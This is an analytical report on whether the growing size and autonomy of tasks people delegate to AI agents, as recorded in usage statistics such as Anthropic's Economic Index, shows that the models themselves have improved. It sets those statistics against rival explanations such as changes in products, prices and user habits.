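# Rising complexity and autonomy of tasks delegated to AI, as evidence of AI capability

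## What is measured when people hand work to AI

Delegating to AI means giving an AI system a piece of work to carry out, rather than asking it a question. In mid-2025, most use of Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, was conversation between a person and an assistant. A year later, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report*, a growing part of it consisted of long tasks that the system worked through by itself. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has seen a similar shift. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly users of OpenAI's work tool Codex grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

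The companies that run AI systems keep records of how people use them, and some publish statistics. If people now hand over bigger jobs and supervise them less, one natural explanation is that the models have become more capable, but the people and the software they use to reach the models have also changed. How much we can learn about the models from these statistics depends on what the companies record.

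### Why look beyond benchmarks

Researchers usually measure AI capability with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that they give to one model after another. Once models solve nearly all the tasks in a benchmark, scores stop rising even if the models keep improving. Researchers also can't forecast how later models will score on tests hard enough to challenge them because, as *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out, nobody has built those tests yet.

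METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, proposed a way round this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, then estimated the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. That length is the model's time horizon, and it is measured in human time. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, though the model might need only ten minutes for each. Because every task has a length in human minutes, easy and hard tests fit on one scale, and a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent paragraph can be plotted on the same chart as one that writes complex programs.

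A scale with no upper limit has its own problem, because someone has to keep finding longer tasks and timing people on them. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned that the best-known chart in AI, METR's, might soon be obsolete. METR later wrote, in the title of a report, that the capabilities that matter for AI research were "getting harder to measure".

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) doubts that any such number can support the conclusions people draw from it. One more degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but one more point on an AI test isn't always the same increase in capability. Lewis gives the example of a test of making scientific breakthroughs, where any success at all would be transformative and a higher success rate would add little. On another test, the small early gains might be the trivial ones. A higher score is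 decent evidence that one model is better than another, but poor evidence of how much better.

Usage data have the same problem, since "hours of work delegated" doesn't measure capability directly any more than a test score does. But usage data and benchmarks go wrong in different ways. Nobody picked the delegated tasks because they were easy to score. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, make the related point that tests before release can only find what the testers thought to look for. People who bring real tasks also suffer when the work is bad, whereas a benchmark run has no real-world consequences. If benchmark scores and delegation both rise, flaws in the benchmarks are unlikely to be the full explanation.

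The independence is only partial, though. Anthropic (2026) noted in its January Economic Index report that users bring tasks they are fairly confident will work, so the record reflects their expectations as well as the model's abilities. People may also try bigger requests after reading about a benchmark.

### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a developer tells a coding tool that the invoices page shows dates in the wrong format, and asks it to fix that and add a test. The tool passes the message to the model with a list of actions the model may take. The model first outputs a request to search the project for the code that formats dates. The tool runs the search and returns the result to the model. The model's next outputs are requests to open a file, change three lines, write a test and run it. The test fails, so the model changes another line. The test then passes, and the model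 writes a short report and stops.

Each of those tool uses is a tool call. Everything between the developer's message and the stop is one turn. If the developer replies that the customers page has the same fault, a second turn begins, and the connected turns make up a session (OpenAI calls it a "thread"). An agent is an AI system that works this way, using tools over many steps to pursue a goal.

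Agents and chatbots overlap in practice. Johnston and colleagues found that in one week of June 2026, 60.3% of turns in Codex and 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT involved at least one external tool.

The invented session is a little shorter than a typical real one. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns. Each message from the user led to about ten actions on average, and the agent wrote about 2,400 words per turn. In about 2% of sessions, the average was above 100 actions per message.

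Now suppose the same developer makes the same request but has to approve every file edit before it happens, as Claude Code requires by default. The model and the bug are the same, but the agent has less autonomy, meaning that it decides and does less without human direction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a characteristic of a particular deployment that depends on the model, the user's habits and the product. The product includes everything around the model, such as the interface, tools, permissions and default settings. Recorded autonomy can therefore rise even if the model has not changed.

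### Chat logs, agent sessions and API calls

How much of the invoice repair anyone could reconstruct afterwards depends on where it took place.

In a chat window such as Claude.ai or ChatGPT, the developer would paste in code and copy the corrected lines back by hand. The provider has a record only of the conversation, not of whether the developer used the fix or whether it worked. Anthropic's published chat analyses have also tended to cover individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers, and the January 2026 report drew its million Claude.ai conversations from the Free, Pro and Max plans.

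A less obvious weakness is that each Economic Index report before the June 2026 edition used a sample from a single seven-day period. Once Anthropic began sampling every day, it found that the personal share of conversations rises from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and that tax questions are eight times as common in mid-April as they are on average in May. A difference between two weekly samples taken months apart may therefore partly reflect the time of year.

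Coding agents leave a much fuller record. Anthropic runs both the model and Claude Code, as OpenAI does with Codex, so it can follow a session from the first message to the last, time each turn, and see when the user approved, interrupted or gave up. But these records cover a narrower range of work, mostly software. The Claude Code study also excluded runs that a script starts with no person in the conversation, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Session records are also limited to what happens inside the product, so they can include a passing test but not whether the team threw the code away a week later.

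Johnston and colleagues use OpenAI's data to compare individual accounts, organisations and OpenAI's own staff, but they estimate task size only from a 0.1% sample of individual accounts whose owners let OpenAI train on their data. The trend in task size therefore doesn't cover companies.

The API (application programming interface) lets a customer's own software send requests to a model. Thousands of businesses build products on it, so it offers the widest view of how agents work in practice, but only as individual requests. If a firm had built its own coding agent on Claude, Anthropic would see the call that edits the invoice file, along with the instructions and conversation sent with it, but could not reliably link that call to the others in the same job. API traffic therefore provides no session lengths or turn times.

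Sampling single calls also skews the results, because an agent that makes 200 small edits counts 200 times. Software engineering made up nearly half of the autonomy study's sample of 998,481 calls, but repeated file edits probably inflate that share. Anthropic could not tell whether a person later reviewed the result, or whether an alarming action was real or part of a security test.

A handful of companies hold all three records. Tamkin and colleagues list the reasons why so little is published: the conversations are private, reading them can be distressing, there are far too many for humans to review, and the data could reveal information about a company's customers to competitors. Outsiders can use what the companies choose to publish, or public collections such as WildChat, which, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, lean towards casual use.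 They also have a few other options. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines automatic activity logs from Claude Code with data from GitHub, the code-hosting site. In 2026, Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR investigate their own questions using samples of roughly 250,000 conversations each. Still, most of the evidence comes from firms that sell the models they describe.

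### How a transcript becomes a percentage

Researchers at these companies generally have a language model read the conversations they study, and the researchers see only the totals. Anthropic's version of this method, originally called Clio, is now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes its current form.

The pipeline draws a random sample of transcripts. A model reads each one and answers a fixed list of questions written by the researchers, such as what task the user is working on and how long a skilled person would need for it. Ordinary code handles simple counts, including the number of human messages. The pipeline then tallies the numeric and multiple-choice answers directly.

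Open-ended answers take more steps to process. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar answers get similar numbers. A standard algorithm then sorts the answers into groups, and a model writes a title and summary for each group. The invoice repair might go into a group called "fix formatting bugs in web applications", and the researcher would see that title, the summary and the group's share of the total.

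The pipeline protects privacy in several ways. The prompts include instructions to leave out identifying details, both when the model answers the questions and when it writes the summaries. The pipeline discards any group with too few conversations or accounts; *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a security paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example cut-off. Finally, another model checks each summary for private details. Specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the data in the 2026 pilot and failed. In the original paper's example, running the whole process on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

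It is harder to establish how far the labels can be trusted. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics, and the pipeline put 94% of them in the right category, against 5% for guessing. But recognising a topic is easier than judging whether the work succeeded or how long it would have taken a person, and those judgements have been only partly checked. In the Claude Code study, automatic logs recorded code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model labelled as writing or changing code. Johnston and colleagues tested their estimates of human working time on 1,000 problems from a competitive programming site. The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and of 0.69 with the site's difficulty rating. These correlations are high enough to tell big requests from small ones, but they don't show that an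 estimate of "eight hours" is accurate, and contest puzzles are tidier than most real work.

The weakest point may be the questions themselves. A model that has to answer a question about every conversation will produce an answer even if the conversation has nothing to do with it. Anthropic gives a hypothetical example in which the model is asked about each user's attitude to running, and someone who wants book recommendations might be labelled as disliking exercise. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. In the pilot, Anthropic withdrew one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that bad phrasing had produced misleading categories. Measuring a trend over time also requires keeping the wording and the labelling model the same, or at least checking what happens when they change.

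The rule against small groups is a particular problem for studying capability. If a new model makes a new kind of task possible, only a few people will attempt it at first, and the pipeline will drop their attempts.

### What a change in the labels could mean

A year later, the developer might ask the agent to move the entire billing system to new currency rules, switch on auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking permission, and go to lunch. The data would then differ in several ways at once. The user has handed over a complete task, the agent has run longer without interruption, and the job is larger in human-equivalent time, the time a skilled person would have needed.

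A better model would explain why people hand AI more complex tasks and let it work more autonomously. So would developers learning, over hundreds of sessions, how to phrase large requests and when to leave the agent alone, or a product gaining better tools and a more convenient permissions menu. Published averages may also rise through a composition effect, in which new users who always worked this way join the existing ones and nobody's behaviour changes.

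A change in one of these labels shows that models have become more capable only if it would not have happened otherwise. Larger requests alone don't show this, because anyone can ask a weak model to rewrite a billing system. The evidence is stronger if the same kind of user, in the same product, keeps handing over larger jobs and getting working results, since disappointed people usually stop asking. It is strongest if the change arrives with a new model while the users and the product stay the same. Usage data rarely isolate the model's effect this well, but researchers can look for cases that do. For METR's part of the 2026 pilot, Anthropic drew the Claude Code sample from a period spanning a model release so that METR could compare use before and after.

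## How a stronger model changes what people delegate

People hand over a job when they expect that to cost less than doing it themselves. Handing it over has its own costs: explaining the job, watching the AI work, checking the result and, if the AI fails, doing the job again. As a rule of thumb, delegation pays when

specifying + supervising + reviewing + (1 − p) × redoing < doing it unaided,

where p is the chance that the AI succeeds.

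Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand, writing instructions for an AI takes 5 minutes, and reviewing its result takes 10. If the AI succeeds with probability p, and a failure means doing the whole task by hand, delegating takes 15 + 60(1 − p) minutes on average. That is less than 60 whenever p is above 0.25, so it can make sense to use an AI that fails most of the time, as long as its failures are quick to spot.

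If the tool also requires approval before every step, and giving those approvals takes another 25 minutes, the average time becomes 40 + 60(1 − p) minutes, so delegating saves time only if p exceeds two thirds. With an AI that succeeds half the time, delegating takes 70 minutes on average, and the person does the job by hand. If the approvals are removed, the average falls to 45 minutes and the person delegates the job. A new hour-long task would then appear in the usage data as running unattended, although the AI is no better than before.

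The example's 25 minutes is right only if people read what they approve. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Removing the approval prompts would save these developers a few clicks, so it should change their behaviour less than the example suggests. Checking the finished work is harder to avoid. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, cites a study in which verification took 22.4% of session time.

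### Why longer tasks become worth delegating

People also choose how much to hand over at once. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats a job as a series of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, give it to the AI and check the result, or let the AI run several steps in a row, called a chain, and check only the last. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the worker retries until one does, a step that takes 15 minutes per attempt to prompt and check takes 15/p minutes on average. For the hour-long task, delegating therefore saves time when p is above 0.25, the same threshold as before.

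A chain succeeds only if every step in it succeeds, but the worker pays for just one check. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps:

- The first takes 25 units of time by hand and just as long to prompt and check, and the AI gets it right 95% of the time.
- The second takes 6 by hand or 3.5 to prompt and check, but the AI manages it only 30% of the time.
- The third takes 8 by hand or 4 to prompt and check, with 90% success.

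If each step is assigned separately, the first two should go to the human, and the whole job takes 35.4 units of the worker's time. Having the AI do all three steps in a chain takes 15.6 units on average. The chain works on only about one attempt in four, but each attempt takes just 4 units. The AI is given a step that it does badly because stopping for a human would take more time.

That result depends on some optimistic assumptions. Checking a rewritten billing system surely takes longer than checking its last step, and a model that can't do a step may fail on the tenth attempt as well as the first. Demirer and colleagues point out that chaining steps is still worthwhile if longer chains take longer to check, provided the extra checking takes less work than doing the added step separately. They don't offer a similar defence of the assumption that retries are independent.

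In this theory, a better AI makes longer chains worthwhile, but delegation grows in jumps. In a two-step example, the AI's quality is a number between 0 and 1. Below 0.5, the worker doesn't use the AI. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, the worker delegates only the easy step, and above that, both steps. The AI could improve from 0.55 to 0.90 without changing what this worker delegates, and then a tiny improvement would lead the worker to delegate both steps. The size of a change in delegation is therefore a poor guide to the size of the change in ability.

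There is some evidence that people delegate chains of consecutive steps to AI. Using data from Anthropic's Economic Index, Demirer and colleagues found that AI-executed steps sit next to each other far more often than they would by chance. Similar steps were also more likely to go to the AI in workflows where it handled the neighbouring steps. A language model guessed the order of tasks within each occupation, but the chains also appeared in business processes that practitioners had put in order themselves.

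Even if each person's delegation jumps at some point, the total across users may rise smoothly. Thousands of users have different jobs and trade-offs, so they cross their thresholds for delegating at different times. This weakens an argument Anthropic made about Claude Code, where the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. Anthropic reasoned that a pure capability effect would have produced sharp jumps at each launch. It would have if everyone had reacted on launch day, but a stronger model that people discover gradually would also produce a smooth curve.

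### Two routes to the same two-hour task

A product change can look like a large gain in a model's ability. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need, and that the time people spend explaining, approving and reviewing a task grows in proportion to its length. A model with a time horizon of one hour then succeeds on 71% of half-hour tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 25% of two-hour tasks.

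With approvals on, p must exceed two thirds, so the longest task worth delegating takes about 35 minutes. Turning approvals off lowers the threshold to 0.25 and raises the limit to two hours. To reach two hours with approvals on, the model's horizon would have to grow to nearly three and a half hours. Someone who saw only the size of requests couldn't tell whether approvals had been turned off or the model's horizon had more than tripled.

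Success rates on tasks of a fixed length would distinguish turning off approvals from improving the model. The AI still completes 71% of half-hour tasks after approvals are turned off, but 90% after the model improves. If tasks of every length up to the limit are equally common, turning off approvals cuts the average success rate over all delegated work from 82% to 54%, because people start delegating jobs that are more likely to fail. With the stronger model, the average stays at 82% because people use the extra ability to attempt longer tasks. The average success rate can therefore stay flat despite a large gain in capability if people delegate longer tasks.

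Even success at a fixed task size doesn't isolate the model's contribution, because p also depends on the user and the product. It rises when a developer learns to write clearer instructions, or when a product update lets the agent run its own tests. Either change would lead to larger requests, less supervision and better results, as a stronger model would.

### When users misjudge the AI

So far the user has known p, but in practice people have to guess it. Suppose the AI succeeds half the time, approvals are off, and the user believes it succeeds only 20% of the time. The user expects delegation to take 63 minutes and does the job by hand. After learning the true rate, the user expects 45 minutes and delegates the job, so the delegated tasks again grow even though the AI has not changed.

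*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested how people learn how accurate an AI is on different tasks. The 240 participants worked with a scripted AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images. For each item, they either accepted the AI's output or relied on themselves. They delegated more when they believed the AI was more accurate. Their beliefs moved in the right direction after each result, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, requires.

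Participants also carried their impressions from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with a belief about 3 points higher at the start of the next, even though the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. Someone impressed by an AI's emails might therefore trust it with a tax return even if it has not improved at taxes. The experiment involved quick choices about prepared answers, which is very different from running a coding agent for an afternoon. Still, if people learn this slowly, delegation could keep rising long after a model stops improving. Consistent with this, Anthropic found that Claude Code users turn on auto-approve more often as they gain experience.

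People who overestimate an AI learn from the failures when they delegate to it, but people who underestimate it may never find out because they don't try. Gans (2026) calls this the abstention trap in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. In this theory, users gradually learn where an AI is reliable and avoid tasks that look risky. If a new version improves at those tasks, users don't change their behaviour until something prompts them to try one. A real gain in capability can therefore show up in usage data many months late or not at all, so flat delegation is only weak evidence that models have stalled.

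### When people stop checking

Less supervision is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a failure takes 60 minutes to fix if the user catches it at review and 180 if they miss it. With p at 0.8, skipping the 10-minute review adds an average of 24 minutes of repair time, so the user checks. If p rises to 0.95, the average falls to 6 minutes and the review stops being worthwhile. But the review also stops being worthwhile at p = 0.8 if a missed failure takes only 100 minutes to fix, because skipping it then adds an average of 8 minutes. A user who moves from payroll software to a hobby website will therefore supervise less even if the AI hasn't changed.

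*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyzes a more general version in which the worker chooses how carefully to check. The best choice is always to do the work by hand, to delegate and check, or to delegate without checking, and a small change in circumstances can change which of these is best. A worker who rarely spots the AI's mistakes gains little from checking, so delegation without checking may reflect a weak reviewer as easily as a strong model.

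Delegation also doesn't require the AI to be better than the person. Huang and colleagues illustrate their theory with one clinician's diagnoses of 38 cases. The clinician matched the experts on every condition in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% with the AI's help, while the AI alone managed 36.8%. The drop with AI help amounts to two cases, far too few to establish a loss of accuracy. The help also cut the time per case by about a third, and a busy person might reasonably accept a possible small loss of accuracy to save that time.

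People may also check AI work less as they get used to it. *Waypoint* cites research in which reviewers gave more approvals and left fewer comments on individual lines as they saw more agent-written code. They may have learned that the code was good, or they may have grown tired of reading it.

Users and product designers can also reduce the time and effort that supervision takes. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers supervise agents on their own projects, then looked for the same patterns in Reddit discussions. Developers saved effort by planning more carefully at the start, having other agents check the work, and turning advice they kept repeating into reusable instructions. If such measures cut the 15 minutes in the opening example to 6, delegation would save time on average at any p above 0.1.

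When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers grant more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents whose actions are limited, visible or easy to undo. An undo button doesn't make the AI more capable, but it reduces the harm from a failure. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that close monitoring of high-stakes work can cost so much that it is cheaper to have a human do the work.

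Price changes the same threshold. If a person values an hour at $60, an AI run that costs $20 adds the equivalent of 20 minutes, and p must exceed 0.58 for delegation to be worthwhile. At $10, p must exceed 0.42, so halving the price makes the person delegate at p = 0.5. Under a flat subscription, as Demirer and colleagues note, one more run costs the customer nothing. Switching customers from paying per use to a subscription could therefore increase delegation much as a price cut would.

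Time doesn't capture every reason people have for delegating a task or keeping it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about everyday and work tasks they might give to an agent. People wanted more automation if they trusted the agent, had used AI for that task before or expected to save money. They wanted less if they feared losing the satisfaction of doing the task themselves. These are stated preferences rather than behaviour, but they suggest that people will keep some work for themselves however good AI becomes.

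### Rival causes and their traces

The table shows the expected effect of each cause if everything else stays the same. "Success" means the success rate on tasks of a given size, because the overall rate also depends on which tasks people choose.

| Cause | Task size | Supervision | Success | When it should appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable model | Larger, sometimes in jumps | Less | Higher | From a model release, often with a delay |
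| User learns that the AI is better than expected | Larger | Less | Unchanged | As tenure grows |
| User gives better instructions | Larger | Less | Higher | As tenure grows |
| Product gives the agent better tools | Larger | Less | Higher | With a product update |
| Approval or review takes less effort | Larger | Less | Unchanged, or lower if people catch fewer errors early | With a new setting, default or working method |
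| Failures do less harm | Larger | Less | Unchanged | With a change in the work or better ways to undo it |
| Lower price | Larger | Little change | Unchanged | With a price change |
| Different users | Either way | Either way | Either way | As people join or leave |

The changes that attract the most attention, larger tasks and less supervision, appear in nearly every row. Success on tasks of a given size rules out some of the rival explanations. Timing also helps, although companies often release a model and update the product together. Composition effects could be large, since Wu and colleagues found that autonomy varied much more between developers than between kinds of development work.

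### How strong the evidence is

The likelihood ratio is one measure of how strongly the observed rise in delegation supports capability growth. It is the probability of that rise if capability grew, divided by its probability if capability stayed the same while users and products changed. Multiplying the earlier odds of growth by this ratio gives the updated odds, so a ratio of 1 means the rise is no evidence at all.

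A raw trend, such as a rise in the average size of requests across all users, is weak evidence of capability growth. The rise is very likely if models improved, say 90%, but a year of new users, practice and product updates might well have produced it anyway, say 60%. That makes the rise 1.5 times as likely if models improved as if they didn't. Someone who began at even odds, setting benchmarks aside, should now think it 60% likely that capability grew.

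Now suppose the same people, using an unchanged product, hand over larger tasks after a new model arrives. Even if the model did improve, this is somewhat less likely, perhaps 75%, because some people stick to their habits or never discover what it can do. If the model is no more capable, the probability might be only 15%, because neither new users nor product updates can explain the rise. The rise is therefore five times as likely if the model improved, which would raise a 50% prior probability of improvement to 83%. These figures are illustrations, not estimates. The 15% mostly reflects the experience these people have gained, so a comparison that also allowed for tenure would lower it.

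Several measures rising together are not necessarily stronger evidence of capability than one. Suppose that whole-task requests, unattended running time and task size all increase, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If the three were independent, their combined ratio would be about 3.4, enough to raise a 50% probability to 77%. But switching on auto-approve may lead a user to hand over complete jobs, leave the agent alone for longer and choose bigger tasks. If a single cause like this explains all three increases, the combined ratio is still only about 1.5, and the probability should rise to about 60%, as it would for one increase alone.

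## The share of conversations that hand over a whole task

Since February 2025, Anthropic has published estimates of how often people hand Claude a complete task and how often they work through it with the model. Its models improved a great deal over that period. If better models lead people to delegate more, the effect would probably appear in these estimates.

### Five ways of working with Claude

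Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, introduced the classification that Anthropic still uses. It has five types:

- In a directive conversation, the user hands over a complete task with little further input, such as putting technical documentation into a particular format.
- In a feedback loop, the user reports the result of each attempt. Someone asks Claude to repair a Python script, runs the new version and comes back with the next error message.
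- In task iteration, the user and Claude refine something over several messages. The user might ask for a draft marketing strategy and then want concrete metrics added.
- In learning, the user wants an explanation, for instance of how neural networks work.
- In validation, the user has already done the work, such as writing a database query, and wants Claude to check it.

Anthropic classifies directive conversations and feedback loops as automation and the other three types as augmentation. Handa and colleagues found that most directive conversations involved writing or other content, while nearly all feedback loops involved code.

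The line between the two groups is blurry. In the original definition of a feedback loop, the feedback came from the environment, such as an error message. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic gives the example of a feedback loop in which a user asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. By the original definitions, that looks more like task iteration, which is a form of augmentation.

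Handa and colleagues also checked 150 labels by hand and judged 90.7% of them the best choice. The conversations came from users who had sent Anthropic feedback, so they may not be typical. An error rate of about 9% would barely affect a trend if the errors stayed the same from one report to the next, but Anthropic has changed the labelling model several times, so the errors may have changed too.

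### Five samples in fourteen months

Anthropic has published the split for five samples of about a million Claude.ai conversations each. The last column covers its API, which it began to analyse in August 2025.

| Sample | Models in use | Labelling model | Directive | Automation | Augmentation | API automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–23 December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27% | 41% | 56% | – |
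| 11 days after the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | Mostly Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | About 43% | 57% | – |
| 4–11 August 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 39% | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| 13–20 November 2025 | Mostly Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 45% | 52% | About 75% |
| 5–12 February 2026 | Claude Sonnet (the default), Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | – | About 32% | 44% | 53% | Sharply lower |

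Handa and colleagues originally reported 43% automation and 57% augmentation for the first sample. Anthropic's later reports give 41% and 56%, probably because they also count conversations that fit none of the five types. The second row uses the original way of counting. For that sample, Anthropic found the overall balance almost unchanged, although learning conversations had risen from about 23% to 28%. The February automation figure comes from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's March report. Subtracting about 12% for feedback loops from that figure leaves about 32% for directive use.

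Each sample contains a million conversations, so chance alone would move these percentages by only about a tenth of a point. Even the small changes therefore have a cause other than chance, though not necessarily the model.

The June 2026 report doesn't extend the series, because its main text gives no overall automation share. It was still the latest edition in mid-November, when Anthropic's dashboard for the index showed a last update of 26 June.

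### The jump in 2025 and its reversal

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) described the August result as users "entrusting Claude with more autonomy". The report suggested that models might be getting more right at the first attempt, so that users needed fewer follow-ups. Users might also have grown more confident with practice, or the user base might have changed. The report ruled out a change in the mix of tasks as the whole explanation, because directive use had risen across a wide range of occupations.

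Their most specific evidence for better models came from coding. The share of conversations about creating new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6%, while the share about debugging fell from 16.1% to 13.3%. Both changes would be expected if the code worked the first time more often. But 3.4 percentage points of the rise came from a single category, "write new programs or modify existing programs", which can include fixing old ones. Within debugging, two nearly identical categories for correcting errors in existing software moved in opposite directions, one from 2.5% to 3.8% and the other from 4.8% to 2.7%. Some of the shift may therefore reflect how the labelling model assigned conversations to overlapping categories.

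In the table, directive use rose by 12 points but automation by only 8, so feedback loops, in which people paste error messages back to the model, must have shrunk from about 14% of conversations to about 10%. Better code would explain the drop, but so would programmers moving to Claude Code, where the agent runs the code and reads the errors itself.

Three months later, directive conversations had fallen from 39% to 32%, reversing most of the earlier increase, even though Claude Sonnet 4.5 had become the main model. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) suggested that new product features might have encouraged collaboration, naming file creation, memory that lasts between conversations, and Skills (reusable instructions for particular kinds of work). This is possible, but the same features could just as well have explained a rise in directive use, since a model that can produce a finished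 spreadsheet and remember the user's preferences needs less back-and-forth.

The school calendar doesn't account for much of the decline either. August is a holiday month in many countries, and educational tasks had grown to 15% of conversations by November. But the increase in augmentation came mainly from task iteration rather than learning, and it appeared across most kinds of work.

The February 2026 sample is a further test, because Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 since the previous sample and released Opus 4.6 around the time of this one. Paying users chose an Opus model for 51% of their conversations, according to Anthropic's March report (2026). Even so, augmentation edged up again. The sample also overlapped with Super Bowl advertisements, which Anthropic notes brought in many first-time users. These new users should have raised the directive share, since longer-standing users are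 less directive in chat, but the share hardly moved.

The idea that people delegate more of their conversations as models improve fits the first eight months of data but not the next six. The fall in directive use is not evidence that models got worse between August and November, so the earlier rise of similar size is only weak evidence that they had improved.

Anthropic concluded in January that the August spike had exaggerated a real upward trend, because automation was still higher than a year before. Whether that conclusion is right depends on the labelling model.

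### Whether the samples are comparable

Because changing the labelling model could distort the comparison, Appel and colleagues labelled the August conversations again with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic had used for the previous report. Directive use still rose significantly, but automation was 45% instead of 49%. With the older labelling model, automation therefore rose only about half as much since the first sample as the eight points measured with the newer one.

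For the November sample, Anthropic switched again, to Sonnet 4.5, and noted that such changes tend to have modest effects. Four points is modest compared with the whole, but it equals both the fall in automation between August and November and the rise between the first sample and November.

That leaves two plausible accounts of the year. If Sonnet 4.5 labels conversations much as Sonnet 4 did, the autumn fall in automation was real, but the rise over the year largely disappears. If it labels them more as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, the rise over the year was real and the autumn fall largely disappears. In both cases, automation ended the year no more than about four points up. Relabelling all the samples with one model would show which account is right.

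Other changes matter less for this series. The first report left out conversations unrelated to any job. The second included them, which Anthropic found made little difference. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a newer version of the US government's occupational codes. That affects which occupation a task belongs to, but not whether the user delegated it.

The June 2026 report is a clearer break in the series. Anthropic moved to continuous sampling and also combined chat with Cowork, its product for longer agentic tasks. Any automation share calculated from the combined data would partly reflect the addition of a product built for delegation, so it should start a new series.

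### Why automation fell in the API

Automation has always been more common in the API, where usually nobody is waiting to reply. In November 2025, 64% of API records were directive, twice the share in chat. In February 2026, API automation "decreased sharply", according to Anthropic, which gives no figure in the main text.

PPC Land's trade-press article *experienced claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening* attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. Taken at face value, the fall would mean that businesses had started delegating less just as the models improved. Classification could plausibly produce such a fall because Claude Code's jobs appear in the API data as many separate calls, which made up a large share of the sampled traffic by February. If a programmer corrects the agent twice during a long session, many of the later calls may look like collaboration,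 even though the agent did nearly all the work.

Coding's move from chat to the API could also have lowered the automation share in both places, if coding is more automated than other chat use but less automated than other API use. Coding was more automated than other chat use in early 2025, when computing tasks in chat were split almost evenly between automation and augmentation.

### Easy tasks need less discussion

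Even if it were measured consistently, the share of directive conversations would not show how difficult the tasks are or how much the model decides for itself. A request to translate a paragraph into French is directive, because the user hands over the whole task and needs no follow-up, but it is easy and leaves the model little to decide. Anthropic makes this point in its January report to explain why it measures autonomy separately, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its other reports support this, with translators' tasks among the most directive in early 2025 and translations among the outputs with the least autonomy in 2026.

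Harder work often takes more turns. For the June 2026 report, Anthropic compared work conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations with those matched to the worst-paid third. In the better-paid group, Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. A user who spends an afternoon building a financial model with Claude may have given it far more work than someone who asks for ten translations in separate conversations. But the modelling session counts as one conversation, probably labelled task iteration, while the translations count as ten directive conversations.

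Automation can be a poor proxy for capability, as a comparison of chat and the API in November 2025 shows. API use was far more automated, but its tasks would have taken a person 1.7 hours on average, against 3.1 hours for tasks in chat. Claude also had less autonomy in the API and succeeded in 49% of cases, against 67% in chat. Some of this gap arises because a single API record may capture only part of a job.

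A directive label also doesn't mean that the delegation worked. A conversation can have minimal back-and-forth because someone asks for a report, gets a poor one and leaves, or because they take a rough draft and spend two hours rewriting it in a word processor. Handa and colleagues acknowledged the second problem and pointed out that the true share of augmentation could be higher than their figures suggest.

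A more capable model can reduce the directive share. If it becomes good enough to help with difficult projects that people used to do alone, they may begin with long, collaborative conversations. These count as augmentation, even though the model is helping with harder work than before.

### More automation in poorer countries

Comparing countries largely rules out differences between models as an explanation, because people around the world use broadly the same Claude models at the same time. Appel and colleagues measured each country's use of Claude relative to its working-age population. Use was 4.6 times the level expected for a country's population in Singapore and 2.9 times in Canada, but only 0.27 times in India and 0.2 times in Nigeria. Use per person rises strongly with national income.

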